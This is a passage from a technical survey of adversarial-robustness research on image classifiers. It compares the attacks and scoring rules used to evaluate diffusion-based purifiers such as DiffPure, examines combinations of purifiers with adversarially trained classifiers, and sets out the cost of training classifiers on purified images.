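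The same paper tested four robust WideResNet-70-16 classifiers, which kept 64.26% to 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure would rank above all of them with its first published accuracy of 71.29%, but at 45.83% it trails them by 18 to 25 points. The reversal is less clear on ImageNet at 4/255, where Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best robust classifier they tested, though they ran only 20 attack steps on the purifier there.

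### AutoAttack and PGD rank differently on the two defenses

AutoAttack is the usual test for robust classifiers. It combines four attacks, adjusts the step size automatically, and normally finds more errors than PGD. In Lee and Kim's comparison, one robust classifier had 69.03% accuracy under PGD and 66.10% under AutoAttack.

Against purifiers the order is reversed, and PGD is the stronger attack. *ADBM* ran both attacks on DiffPure with full gradients and 20 EOT samples, and accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. The PGD figure differs from 45.83% because this version of DiffPure used five reverse steps that add no noise. PGD was also stronger under an $\ell_2$ bound of 1, but only by three points, 60.8% against 63.87%. Lee and Kim had already found the same pattern at 8/255, with 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD.

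ADBM suggests that AutoAttack's step-size rule may work poorly against a randomized purifier. The rule shortens the attack's steps when the loss stops improving, but the purifier's randomness makes the loss vary even when the perturbation stays the same. The rule may react to this noise and shorten the steps too early.

*DiffBreak* complicates this explanation. With corrected gradients and only ten steps, its AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, scored on a single run. That is close to PGD's result in *ADBM*, given *DiffBreak*'s standard error of about three points on 256 images. AutoAttack may therefore be weak against purifiers only when the attack has some other flaw. The number of EOT samples can't fully explain the weakness, because *ADBM* gave both attacks the same number. Until the cause is known, evaluators should run both attacks on every system and take the lower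 result.

*NADD*, from January 2026, reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and calls it the best result for either purification or adversarial training. The method achieves this by adding more noise, which *NADD* conjectures helps to mislead attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. *NADD* also says that the method doesn't depend on obscuring gradients. But if noise disrupts AutoAttack's step-size rule, AutoAttack could overstate the robustness of a noisier purifier, so a PGD result with EOT matters more than usual. Such a test is easier to run on *NADD* because it needs fewer than 38 time steps, which allows full backpropagation.

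### Attacks since DiffPure

Averaging gradients over a purifier's random runs, as EOT does, can weaken an attack. Suppose half of the runs fail when the attacker brightens a patch of the image, and the other half fail when the attacker darkens it. The two gradients cancel and EOT makes no progress, although brightening the patch would break half of the runs. DiffHammer, by Wang and colleagues, tries to avoid this. It estimates which of the sampled runs share a weakness and gives their gradients most of the weight. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with two groups of runs, averaging does worse than attacking one group if the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart.

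DiffHammer also saves time by combining the gradients at the purifier's output, where they take little compute, and backpropagating the total through one representative run instead of all $N$. On DiffPure at the smaller bound of 4/255, it lowered average accuracy over repeated runs to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with EOT. It came close to its best result after 26 steps, whereas PGD needed 125.

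*DiffAttack* (2023) instead added a loss on the partially denoised images to disrupt the reverse process at intermediate steps. It reported outperforming earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin.

*DiffBreak* argues that neither refinement is necessary if the gradients are correct, and that earlier work computed them incorrectly. It found several faults in existing checkpointing code. A common software library rounds the time steps, so code that doesn't correct for this recomputes each reverse step at a slightly different time from the original. Some code didn't reuse the random noise in the backward pass, which hardly matters for plain DiffPure but biases the gradient for guided purifiers. *DiffBreak* also found a mistake in DiffHammer's version of the surrogate method.

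The worst fault is omitting second derivatives when attacking a guided purifier. Such a purifier often computes a gradient as part of cleaning the image, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. MimicDiffusion, which had reported 92.67% robust accuracy, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so without second derivatives the attacker gets no useful signal about the input. When *DiffBreak* included them in the attack and purified each image 128 times, a majority vote was right on 25.78% of the images, and only 2.73% were classified correctly in every run. The same fault could inflate the measured robustness of combined defenses in which a robust network guides the diffusion model.

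*DiffBreak* then used its corrected gradients to rerun the attacks on DiffPure. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each image run ten times and scored by the worst run or by majority vote.

| Attack | Worst of 10, as Wang and colleagues reported | Worst of 10, corrected | Majority of 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 36.91 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 39.45 |
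| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 38.28 |

Every attack gets much stronger with the corrections, though part of the drop in the top row may come from a switch from PGD to AutoAttack. *DiffBreak* treats the remaining differences between the attacks as random variation. That's reasonable for the majority vote, where the gap of 1.17 points is three images out of 256. It's less convincing for the worst of ten, where DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the plain full-gradient attack. DiffHammer had no such advantage on the guided purifier GDMP, and under majority voting it did clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the full-gradient attack. So DiffHammer is worth running in addition to the full-gradient attack, but not in place of it.

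All the attacks above stay within the 8/255 bound, but *DiffBreak* also introduces one without it. This attack changes neighboring pixels together, making the change smooth so that the purifier's noise doesn't mask it, and limits the change with a learned measure of visual similarity. Against DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 runs, it left 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With an adversarially trained classifier, apparently also behind DiffPure, accuracy was 0.78%. These numbers count as results on unseen threats and aren't directly comparable with the ones above, because many of the perturbations may exceed 8/255.

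### Scoring repeated submissions

Much of the drop from *ADBM*'s 45.83% to *DiffBreak*'s 17.19% comes from the scoring rule. *DiffBreak*'s result was 48.05% when scored on one run.

The rule matters this much because many images give mixed results. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure ten times on each attacked image and found that 46.3% of the images failed on some runs but not others. They also prove that fewer than $M$ runs cannot give an unbiased estimate of an image's chance of surviving $M$ submissions. If an image survives a single run with probability $p$, that chance is $p^M$, and $N$ runs give unbiased estimates only of polynomials in $p$ up to degree $N$. An unbiased estimate for ten submissions therefore needs at least ten runs per image.

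The rule lowers clean accuracy too. In the same paper, DiffPure classified unattacked images correctly in 90.98% of single runs, but it classified only 76.56% of the images correctly in all ten runs. Anyone who compares worst-of-ten robust accuracy with single-run clean accuracy will attribute some of the purifier's ordinary mistakes to the attacker.

The way evaluators apply the rule is also a problem. According to *DiffBreak*, they check ten runs at every step of the attack and stop as soon as one fails. Over 100 steps, an image has up to 1,000 chances to fail. If each run were right 99% of the time, an image would have a 90% chance of surviving ten runs but only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. A failure during the attack also doesn't mean that the same image will fail when the deployed system draws new noise.

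Evaluators can avoid this by saving the final image and testing it on fresh runs. *DiffBreak* did so when it repeated a protocol by Liu and colleagues, which purifies the final image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if the classifier is wrong on any of them. DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy, with a smaller classifier and only 20 attack steps. That is still low, but it is well above 17.19% even with twice as many runs, partly because the attack was shorter. It is probably closer to what an attacker who resubmits one file could expect.

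Majority voting here requires ten purifications per input, and Lee and Kim found less benefit from it than *DiffBreak* did. In their tests, combining several runs raised clean accuracy by up to 8.17 points but left robust accuracy roughly unchanged.

### How defenders have replied

*ADBM*, itself a defense paper, found that making the purifier slower doesn't give lasting protection. With a sampler that adds no noise during the reverse process, DiffPure kept 41.21% accuracy with 100 reverse steps and 41.41% with one. Shortening the purifier this much to make it usable also cuts the attack's computation a hundredfold, and DiffHammer's 26 steps cut it further. Defenders might object that few real attackers will run 400,000 network calls per image, but these reductions weaken that objection.

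A better reply is that real attackers usually can't see the model. *ADBM* tested attackers who know nothing about the purifier and can't compute gradients. Square and RayS search for a perturbation by trying many altered images, with up to 5,000 steps in this test. SPSA estimates a gradient from the system's outputs. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on the unprotected classifier and submits it to the protected one. The table uses the robust classifier with the highest clean accuracy of the four tested. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

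| Defense | Clean | RayS | Square | SPSA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 93.25 | 81.89 | 76.30 | 82.13 | 90.34 |
| DiffPure | 92.51 | 90.92 | 90.53 | 90.33 | 90.16 |
| ADBM | 91.86 | 91.31 | 91.50 | 90.72 | 90.39 |

DiffPure loses very little accuracy, and it beats the robust classifier by 8 to 14 points in the three query attacks. These results support using a purifier in a service that hides its model and limits queries, where the white-box figures would understate its benefit. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Search attacks keep a change if the system's answer gets worse, and a random purifier can make an answer worse by chance, so the randomness may interfere with these attacks as it does with AutoAttack.

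The results also depend on the attacker not suspecting a purifier. DiffPure's diffusion models are public, so an attacker could build a similar defense and run the full-gradient attack on it. The copy may not need to be exact. Lee and Kim computed attacks on one type of reverse sampler and used them against another. A DDPM purifier, which adds noise in the reverse process, kept 44.77% accuracy when the attacker used the right sampler. When the attacker used DDIM, which adds no noise, accuracy was only about two points higher, at 46.68%. The attacker in that test had the right diffusion model and classifier, so the test doesn't show how much weaker the attack would be if the copy used different networks.

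Other black-box attacks in *ADBM* did more damage. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, four attacks without knowledge of the purifier reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 77.3% on clean images to between 30.1% and 71.9%. DiffPure still did better than the robust classifiers against each attack.

### What a fair test has to report

For each of the four systems in the two-by-two comparison, evaluators should give:

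- the method they used to compute gradients, including whether it covers the guidance and every other path from the input to the answer;
- results for both PGD with EOT and AutoAttack, with the lower one as the headline figure;
- the number of attack steps and EOT samples, and what happens to accuracy when they double each;
- the scoring rule (single run, worst of $N$ or majority vote), applied to fresh runs of the final image and to clean images as well;
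- the number of test images and the spread between repeated attacks;
- black-box results in a separate column, with the query limit and what the attacker knew about the purifier.

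## A purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier

The simplest combination puts an existing purifier in front of an existing robust classifier, with no further training. In the two-by-two comparison this is the bottom right cell, $f_r(g(x))$. Several papers report that it works, but careful measurements are much rarer, and most of them involve purifiers that don't use diffusion.

### DiffPure's own test

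In the DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues, who call the two defenses orthogonal, fed purified CIFAR-10 images to robust classifiers that Rebuffi and coauthors had trained in 2021. They attacked the combined system with AutoAttack under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5, and report a gain in robust accuracy under both. The exact size of the gain is unknown because they show the combination's results only in a bar chart, without exact values.

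The paper gives figures for the other three cells. The table lists robust accuracies in percent. The CIFAR-10 classifiers are WideResNet-70-16 networks, except that the zeros in the first column come from a smaller network. The ImageNet classifiers are ResNet-50s.

| Test | Standard alone | Standard behind DiffPure | Robust alone | Robust behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.00 | 71.29 | 68.56 | Gain, no figure |
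| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0.00 | 80.60 | 81.44 | Gain, no figure |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 0.00 | 40.93 | 37.89 | Not reported |

The combination improved on DiffPure with a standard classifier by more under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$. Nie and colleagues connect this with the robust classifier already being about as good as DiffPure under $\ell_2$. That would make sense if the two defenses failed on different images, because a more robust classifier could then make up for more of DiffPure's failures.

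But the robust classifiers had also trained on extra images, and DiffPure's standard classifier had not. Those images may explain part of the gain, since they probably help by themselves. In the same tables, the version that Rebuffi and coauthors trained without them is 4.1 points less robust under $\ell_\infty$ and 3.7 points less accurate on clean images. Nie and colleagues could have removed this doubt by using that version, which they had already tested alone.

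The test also covers only seen threats, because the two robust classifiers are different networks, each trained for the bound used to attack it. Nobody put the $\ell_\infty$ classifier behind DiffPure and attacked it with $\ell_2$ perturbations or warped images, although such a classifier is weakest against these attacks and a purifier would help most there.

A small gain wouldn't mean much either. The $\ell_\infty$ classifier scores 68.56% on the 512 images in this test and 66.58% on the full test set, so the choice of images alone accounts for two points. DiffPure's lead over this classifier in the first row is 14 images.

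### What the stronger attacks leave open

The attack in DiffPure's test favored the purifier. Nie and colleagues used adjoint gradients, which *NADD* also describes as liable to overstate robust accuracy. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomized defenses, and sensibly kept the lower score. But AutoAttack tends to be weaker than PGD against purifiers, as *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) also reports. The robust classifier alone therefore faced the attack that is hardest on it, while the combination faced one that is weak against its purifier.

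With a standard classifier, later attacks lowered DiffPure's score from 71.29% to the 45.83% that *ADBM* measured, a drop of about 25 points. If the combination's score were too high by the same amount, it would have had to start at 94% to end up above the robust classifier's 68.56%. That is impossible in practice, because the robust classifier gets only 92.23% of clean images right without a purifier, and adding one is unlikely to raise that figure. On this assumption, a defender would have been better off without the purifier.

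The assumption is probably too pessimistic. On many of the images that DiffPure lost to better attacks, a small leftover perturbation was enough to fool a standard classifier, and a robust classifier would withstand some of these. Suppose the combination scored 75% (an invented figure). It would still beat the robust classifier alone if better attacks lowered that score by less than 6.4 points, about a quarter of the drop they caused for DiffPure with a standard classifier. Nobody has published a measurement of how much they would lower the combination's score.

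An experiment in the paper's appendix gives some reason to hope that a robust classifier would help. Nie and colleagues attacked the diffusion model alone, using perturbations that made its output differ as much as possible from its input. This lowered accuracy from 89.02% to 85.04%, while the same attack on the purifier and classifier together lowered it to 75.91%. So large changes to the purified image did less damage than changes chosen to exploit the classifier's mistakes. If that holds under stronger attacks, the choice of classifier matters, because the attacker needs a change that both survives purification and fools that classifier. A robust classifier should leave fewer such changes. However, the experiment used the same gradients as the rest of the paper, and a stronger attack might show that the purifier is easier to manipulate than these results suggest.

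The paper also includes a check for misleading gradients. DiffPure scored 85.42% under Square, an attack that searches without gradients, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack on the same smaller network. Nie and colleagues took this as direct evidence that DiffPure's score didn't come from masked gradients. But DiffPure still lost 25 points to later attacks, so the same check wouldn't settle whether masked gradients inflate the combination's score.

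### A trained purifier with a robust ResNet-18

Lin and colleagues, who developed AToP, tried something similar with a purifier built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that trains in competition with a network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. They had already trained this purifier against attacks. Putting it in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy. These results also appear only in a chart.

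Clean accuracy falls because robust classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images. In the same paper's comparison of ResNet-50s, the standard one scores 94.8% and the one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks scores 86.8%. DiffPure's test may have avoided this loss because its robust classifiers were unusually accurate, thanks in part to the extra data.

In these experiments, Lin and colleagues measured the gain in robustness with a weak attack, BPDA, which they themselves describe as equivalent to attacking the classifier alone. Some of their other results show a known warning sign. Before its adversarial training, one version of the purifier, used with a standard ResNet-18, scored 55.08% under single-step FGSM and 70.90% under 20-step PGD. More steps should make an attack stronger, so when they make it weaker, the gradients are probably pointing the wrong way.

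### Nine defenses and the classifiers under them

Croce and colleagues completed the comparison that is only partial in the DiffPure and AToP charts. They built a suitable attack for each of the nine test-time defenses they evaluated and compared each defense with its underlying classifier. Five of the nine used robust classifiers. Four of these change the input image and so count as purifiers, while the fifth, SODEF, adds a layer to the classifier. The table lists robust accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last column shows how much longer each prediction takes.

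| Defense | As first reported | Classifier alone | With the defense | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On a robust classifier* | | | | |
| Wu and coauthors | 65.70 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra and coauthors) | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-Purifier (Hwang and coauthors) | 52.65 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 40× |
| Mao and coauthors | 63.83 | 59.4 | 58.4 | 407× |
| SODEF (Kang and coauthors) | 57.76 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 2× |
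| *On a classifier with little or no robustness* | | | | |
| Chen and coauthors (at 2/255) | 34.5 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59× |
| Shi and coauthors | 51.02 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 518× |
| Qian and coauthors | 65.07 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 4× |
| Yoon and coauthors | 69.71 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 176× |

All four defenses on weak classifiers helped, but none of the five on robust classifiers did. Part of this contrast arises because a classifier that gets 0% of attacked images right can't get any worse, so even a harmful purifier would look harmless on it. For the same reason, a gain on a standard classifier is poor evidence that the purifier would help a robust one.

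Most of the drops in accuracy on robust classifiers are small. Croce and colleagues generally tested 1,000 images, so a difference of one or two points could partly be chance. For the defense by Wu and coauthors, the effect also depends on the classifier. This defense shifts the image to raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that a wrong prediction is less stable than a right one and will change first. It lowered one robust classifier's accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0%, left a second at 59.2%, and raised a third from 45.0% to 45.2%. The evidence that these defenses don't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The exception is AID-Purifier, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, too much to attribute to chance.

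### How AID-Purifier weakened its classifier

AID-Purifier adds a discriminator, a second network that takes the robust classifier's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that an image has been attacked. At test time, the defense takes ten small gradient steps on the image to minimize that probability, keeping the total change within a fixed bound. The classifier then labels the modified image.

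In the original evaluation, Hwang and coauthors mostly computed perturbations against the classifier alone and then passed the attacked images to the full system. Croce and colleagues repeated this kind of test and also attacked the full system directly, running the purifier at every step of the attack and using BPDA to approximate the purifier's gradient. They used three datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers.

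| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| With AID-Purifier, direct attack | 43.8 | 18.2 | 29.1 |
| With AID-Purifier, transferred attack | 56.0 | 32.3 | 62.0 |

A transferred perturbation is designed for an image that goes straight to the classifier. When AID-Purifier shifts the image first, that may move it back across the boundary from the wrong class to the right one, and the attack fails. Even a shift unrelated to cleaning can do this, because the perturbation wasn't designed to withstand one.

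A direct attack takes the purifier's shift into account by looking for a starting image from which that shift leads to a wrong answer. For at least 55 in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack failed against the classifier alone but succeeded with the purifier in place. This is probably because the attacker's and purifier's shifts add up. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for changes within the attacker's bound, but the purifier then moves the image further, in a direction that the attacker can influence. In the defense by Wu and coauthors, the purifier may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, as much as the attacker may, so the classifier can receive an image 16 steps from the original, twice the distance its training covered.

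On SVHN, the purifier helped even under direct attack, but the classifier was unusually weak. It reached 29.1% robust accuracy with the purifier, while Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40%.

Hwang and coauthors did try an attack that took the purifier into account by combining the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output. It did no better than the transferred attack. Croce and colleagues treat such a result as a fault in the attack. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the transferred attack, so an adaptive attack should never be weaker.

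### Why transferred attacks flatter robust classifiers

Some of the other original evaluations went wrong because AutoAttack, by default, returns the unaltered image if the classifier already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. This doesn't affect tests of the classifier itself, but if the evaluator saves AutoAttack's output and feeds it to a purifier, many of the supposedly attacked images are clean.

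The number of images that reach the purifier unaltered depends on how robust the classifier is. Attacks on a standard classifier nearly always succeed, so nearly every image it originally classified correctly comes back perturbed. SODEF's classifier withstood 53.9% of the attacks, so at least that share of the images reached SODEF unaltered. The setting therefore distorts the bottom right cell of the comparison most, because it makes a purifier look best when the classifier is most robust.

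AutoAttack also stops once the classifier is wrong, so the images it returns tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where a small shift can undo the attack. Croce and colleagues avoided both problems by using APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

SODEF scored 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images, seven points better than its classifier alone, but only 52.2% on perturbations that APGD computed against the same classifier. Croce and colleagues thus showed that the gain was false without using SODEF's gradients.

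The purifier by Mao and coauthors adjusts an image until an auxiliary network represents its randomly altered copies similarly. It scored 67.0% on transferred AutoAttack images and 63.9% on transferred APGD perturbations, both above its classifier's 59.4%. Only an attack on the whole system, with BPDA and 16 EOT samples, brought it below the classifier, to 58.4%. With the random seed fixed, it scored 56.4%, so randomness may account for about two points of the remaining accuracy.

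### A purifier that cannot change the answer

For the anti-adversary defense, the true gain is known in advance. The defense asks the robust classifier for its answer, takes two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in that answer, and classifies the result. If the classifier says "deer", the purifier makes the picture look more like a deer. As Croce and colleagues explain, raising confidence in an answer doesn't change the answer, apart from rare numerical errors. The combination therefore gives the same label as the classifier alone on every image, and in the notation used earlier

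$$f_r(g(x)) = f_r(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \quad\text{so}\quad R(f_r \circ g) = R(f_r).$$

Alfarra and coauthors measured 79.2% robust accuracy for the purifier and classifier together. Croce and colleagues then tested the combination on perturbations that APGD had computed against the classifier alone, and both the classifier and the combination scored 63.7%. The purifier therefore added no robustness, and the first figure was about 15 points too high entirely because the original attack was too weak.

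The error arose because a small change to the image hardly changes the loss when the classifier is almost certain of its answer everywhere, so the attack can't find a better direction. Attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores instead of gradients have the same problem. Croce and colleagues also tried RayS, which uses only the final label. With 10,000 queries per image, it left both systems at 66.6%, the figure in the table.

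A transferred attack was appropriate here but misleading for AID-Purifier. An evaluator can't know beforehand which case applies, so Croce and colleagues recommend running both kinds of attack and using black-box attacks to check that the full defense is more robust than its classifier alone.

### How far these failures apply to diffusion

None of the nine defenses was a diffusion purifier in front of a robust classifier. The four purifiers on robust classifiers all shift the image slightly, using test-time gradients from the classifier or from a network trained on top of it. AID-Purifier's discriminator uses the classifier's internal activations, so if those are misleading, it gets misleading information too. DiffPure, by contrast, adds noise several times larger than the attack, and its diffusion model is independent of the classifier.

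The most closely related of the nine defenses is the purifier by Yoon and coauthors. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one and a half times DiffPure's, and removes it in ten steps with a network that estimates the score, as a diffusion model does. It repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's outputs. Yoon and coauthors had attacked it with BPDA, but Croce and colleagues computed the gradients exactly, which is possible because the defense consists only of ordinary passes through two networks. With these gradients and 200 EOT samples, they reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

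That is still the largest real gain among the nine, on a classifier that scored 0% without the purifier. Adding noise and removing it with an independent model seems to do more than adjusting an image with gradients. But the test used a standard classifier, so it fills only the top row of the two-by-two comparison. It doesn't show how many of the images saved by the purifier would have been classified correctly by a robust classifier anyway.

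Results from two papers roughly fill all four cells for the purifier by Mao and coauthors. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts this purifier in front of a standard classifier, a small ResNet, as a baseline for its own method.

| | No purifier | With Mao and coauthors' purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.00 | 16.01 |
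| Robust classifier | 59.4 | 58.4 |

The rows use different networks and attacks, and the attacks in the top row apparently targeted only the classifier, so 16.01% may be too high. Still, the purifier improved accuracy under attack for the standard classifier but gave no net gain for the adversarially trained classifier. It also lowered the standard classifier's clean accuracy from 92.28% to 74.94%. If purification and adversarial training had helped independently, the purifier would have corrected about 16% of the adversarially trained classifier's errors, and the bottom right cell would have been near 66%.

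Ma and colleagues also repeated Croce and colleagues' attack on the purifier by Shi and coauthors. They measured 3.6% with one network and 11.30% with a wider one, which agrees reasonably well with the earlier 3.7%.

### The missing figure for DiffPure

Since 2022, researchers have produced much better figures for the separate parts. The next table uses results from *ADBM*, Lee and Kim, and *DiffBreak*, in that order. A dash means there is no figure.

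| Test | Standard behind DiffPure | Robust alone | Robust behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.83 | 64.26 to 70.72 | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 38.71 | 39.11 | – |
| CIFAR-10, no pixel bound | 3.13 | – | 0.78 |

None of these results covers all four cells. Only the last row includes a strong attack on the combination, and replacing the standard classifier with a robust one didn't help there. The two percentages correspond to eight and two images out of 256. That attack isn't limited to 8/255, so its results are weak evidence about robustness within that bound. The gray-box gain that *LightPure* reports doesn't supply the missing evidence either.

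On CIFAR-10, a combination with 60% robust accuracy would beat DiffPure with a standard classifier by 14 points but still fall short of the robust classifier alone. A paper that compared the combination only with other purifiers would report this as a success.

A test on ImageNet would be more informative, because the two parts perform almost equally well there. The combination should clearly beat both if they fail on different images, and stay near 39% if they fail on the same ones. Computing time may explain why the cell is empty. Nie and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 classifies an ImageNet picture in 0.062 seconds without DiffPure and in 17.14 seconds with it, at the noise level they used for that dataset. An attack with 20 steps and 20 EOT samples needs 400 purifications per image, which would take almost two hours at that speed if run one at a time, not counting the gradient computation.

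## Training the classifier on purified images

An off-the-shelf robust classifier has not been trained on purified images. A defender can train it on them by freezing the purifier and using its outputs as training data. There are three procedures for doing this. The classifier learns different things from each, and the amount of computation they require can differ by a factor of thirty.

### Three training objectives

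Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier and $g$ the frozen purifier. Clean fine-tuning involves no attack at all:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(g(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

The developers purify ordinary training images and train the classifier to label the results. They average the training loss over both the images and the purifier's random draws.

Transfer training adds attacks, but computes them against the classifier alone and purifies them afterwards:

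$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(g(x+\delta_f)),\, y\big)\right], \qquad \delta_f = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Full adversarial training puts the purifier inside the attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_g\, L\big(f_\theta(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Only full adversarial training prepares the classifier for an attacker who knows about the purifier.

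With a diffusion purifier, transfer training hardly differs from clean fine-tuning, because the purifier removes most of a perturbation generated without taking it into account. Chen and Lu ran PGD against a CIFAR-10 classifier alone and then purified the attacked images with DiffPure. Accuracy was 87.12%, compared with 88.62% on purified clean images. The attacks therefore changed the outcome for a net 1.5% of the images, which leaves the classifier little to learn from them. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fault in the training of older denoisers. They give two possible reasons why those denoisers failed under white-box attack, one being that developers had generated the training attacks without taking the denoiser into account.

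### What a training step costs

Suppose the purifier has $N$ reverse steps and the attack has $K$ steps, with one draw of noise per attack step. When $N$ is large, passes through the diffusion network use most of the compute, so the table counts only those passes, both forward and backward.

| Procedure | Passes per training image | With $N = 100$, $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | $N$ | 100 |
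| Transfer training | $N$ | 100 |
| Full adversarial training, BPDA | $KN + N$ | 1,100 |
| Full adversarial training, exact gradients | $3KN + N$ | 3,100 |

Clean fine-tuning needs no backward pass through the purifier, because the gradient for the classifier's parameters stops at the classifier's input. Transfer training adds $K$ attack steps through the classifier only. With exact gradients and checkpointing, each attack step runs the purifier forward twice and backward once, for $3N$ passes. After the attack, another $N$ passes purify the finished adversarial example for the classifier to train on.

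*ADBM* reports 4.42 seconds per purification when images are processed one at a time, so purifying the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 once takes about 61 hours. Full adversarial training with exact gradients takes 31 times as long, or about 79 days for one pass over the training set. Averaging each gradient over 20 noise draws would increase this to more than four years. Processing images in batches shortens all these times considerably but doesn't change the ratios between them. For clean fine-tuning, developers can also purify the training set a few times, store the copies and reuse them, whereas in adversarial training every update to the classifier makes the old attacks out of date.

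The compute needed for adversarial training is an objection to long reverse processes more than to diffusion purifiers in general, because a one-step purifier needs far less. Carlini and colleagues ran 825 CIFAR-10 images per second through their one-step denoiser and classifier on a single A100 graphics card, so the whole training set takes about a minute. With $N = 1$, checkpointing is unnecessary, and full adversarial training with ten attack steps needs 21 passes per image. An epoch would therefore take roughly 20 minutes, or somewhat more because backward passes usually take longer than forward ones. *ADBM* reports that DiffPure with a noise-free sampler was about as robust with one reverse step as with 100, so using the shorter purifier may not reduce robustness much.

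### The accuracy that purification takes away

Clean fine-tuning is meant to recover the accuracy that a classifier loses when unattacked images are purified. Purifying images with DiffPure lowered the accuracy of the classifiers that Chen and Lu tested from 94.78% to 88.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.66% to 61.96% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they cite a figure of 70.01% from earlier work, compared with 80.85% for the classifier alone. The loss on CIFAR-100 is about three times that on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size, perhaps because telling a hundred classes apart depends more on the fine detail that the diffusion model redraws.

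Chen and Lu blame the fact that classifiers train on recolored and rotated images but diffusion models don't. To test this, they gave ImageNet photographs the color styles of 20 other pictures. Accuracy dropped about twice as much with the diffusion purifiers as with their own non-diffusion purifier.

Some of their other results fit this explanation badly. Under it, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 should pull CIFAR-10 images toward the wrong training set and do more harm than one trained on CIFAR-10. Yet clean accuracy with the CIFAR-100 model was 94.50%, almost the same as with no purifier, while accuracy on attacked images was 69.00% instead of 89.45%. Swapping in the other direction gave the same pattern. One would expect such figures from a purifier that alters images less, so how much the purifier alters images may matter more than the mismatch in training data.

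Retraining the classifier on purified images can repair only part of the damage from purification. The classifier can learn to recognize frogs if purification makes all of them a little smoother. But if purification turns a particular frog into a deer, the information that it was a frog is lost, and training can't recover it.

### What Carlini and colleagues gained from fine-tuning

Carlini and colleagues provide the best data on clean fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a Wide-ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), on training images that they had noised and then denoised in one step. The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of images that the system provably labels correctly under any perturbation up to the given $\ell_2$ length.

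| Classifier | 0 (clean) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, about one and a half times DiffPure's, except in the last column, where it is 0.5. Without noise or denoising, the Wide-ResNet classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and the ViT 97.9%. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points that the Wide-ResNet had lost, and about 3 of the ViT's 10. Some of the remaining errors are cases in which the system abstained because the vote was too close.

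Certified accuracy improved more. At a length of 0.5, the Wide-ResNet gained 8.1 points. The radius of a certificate depends on how lopsided the vote over the noised and denoised copies is. If a fraction $p$ of the copies gets the right label, the standard formula gives

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

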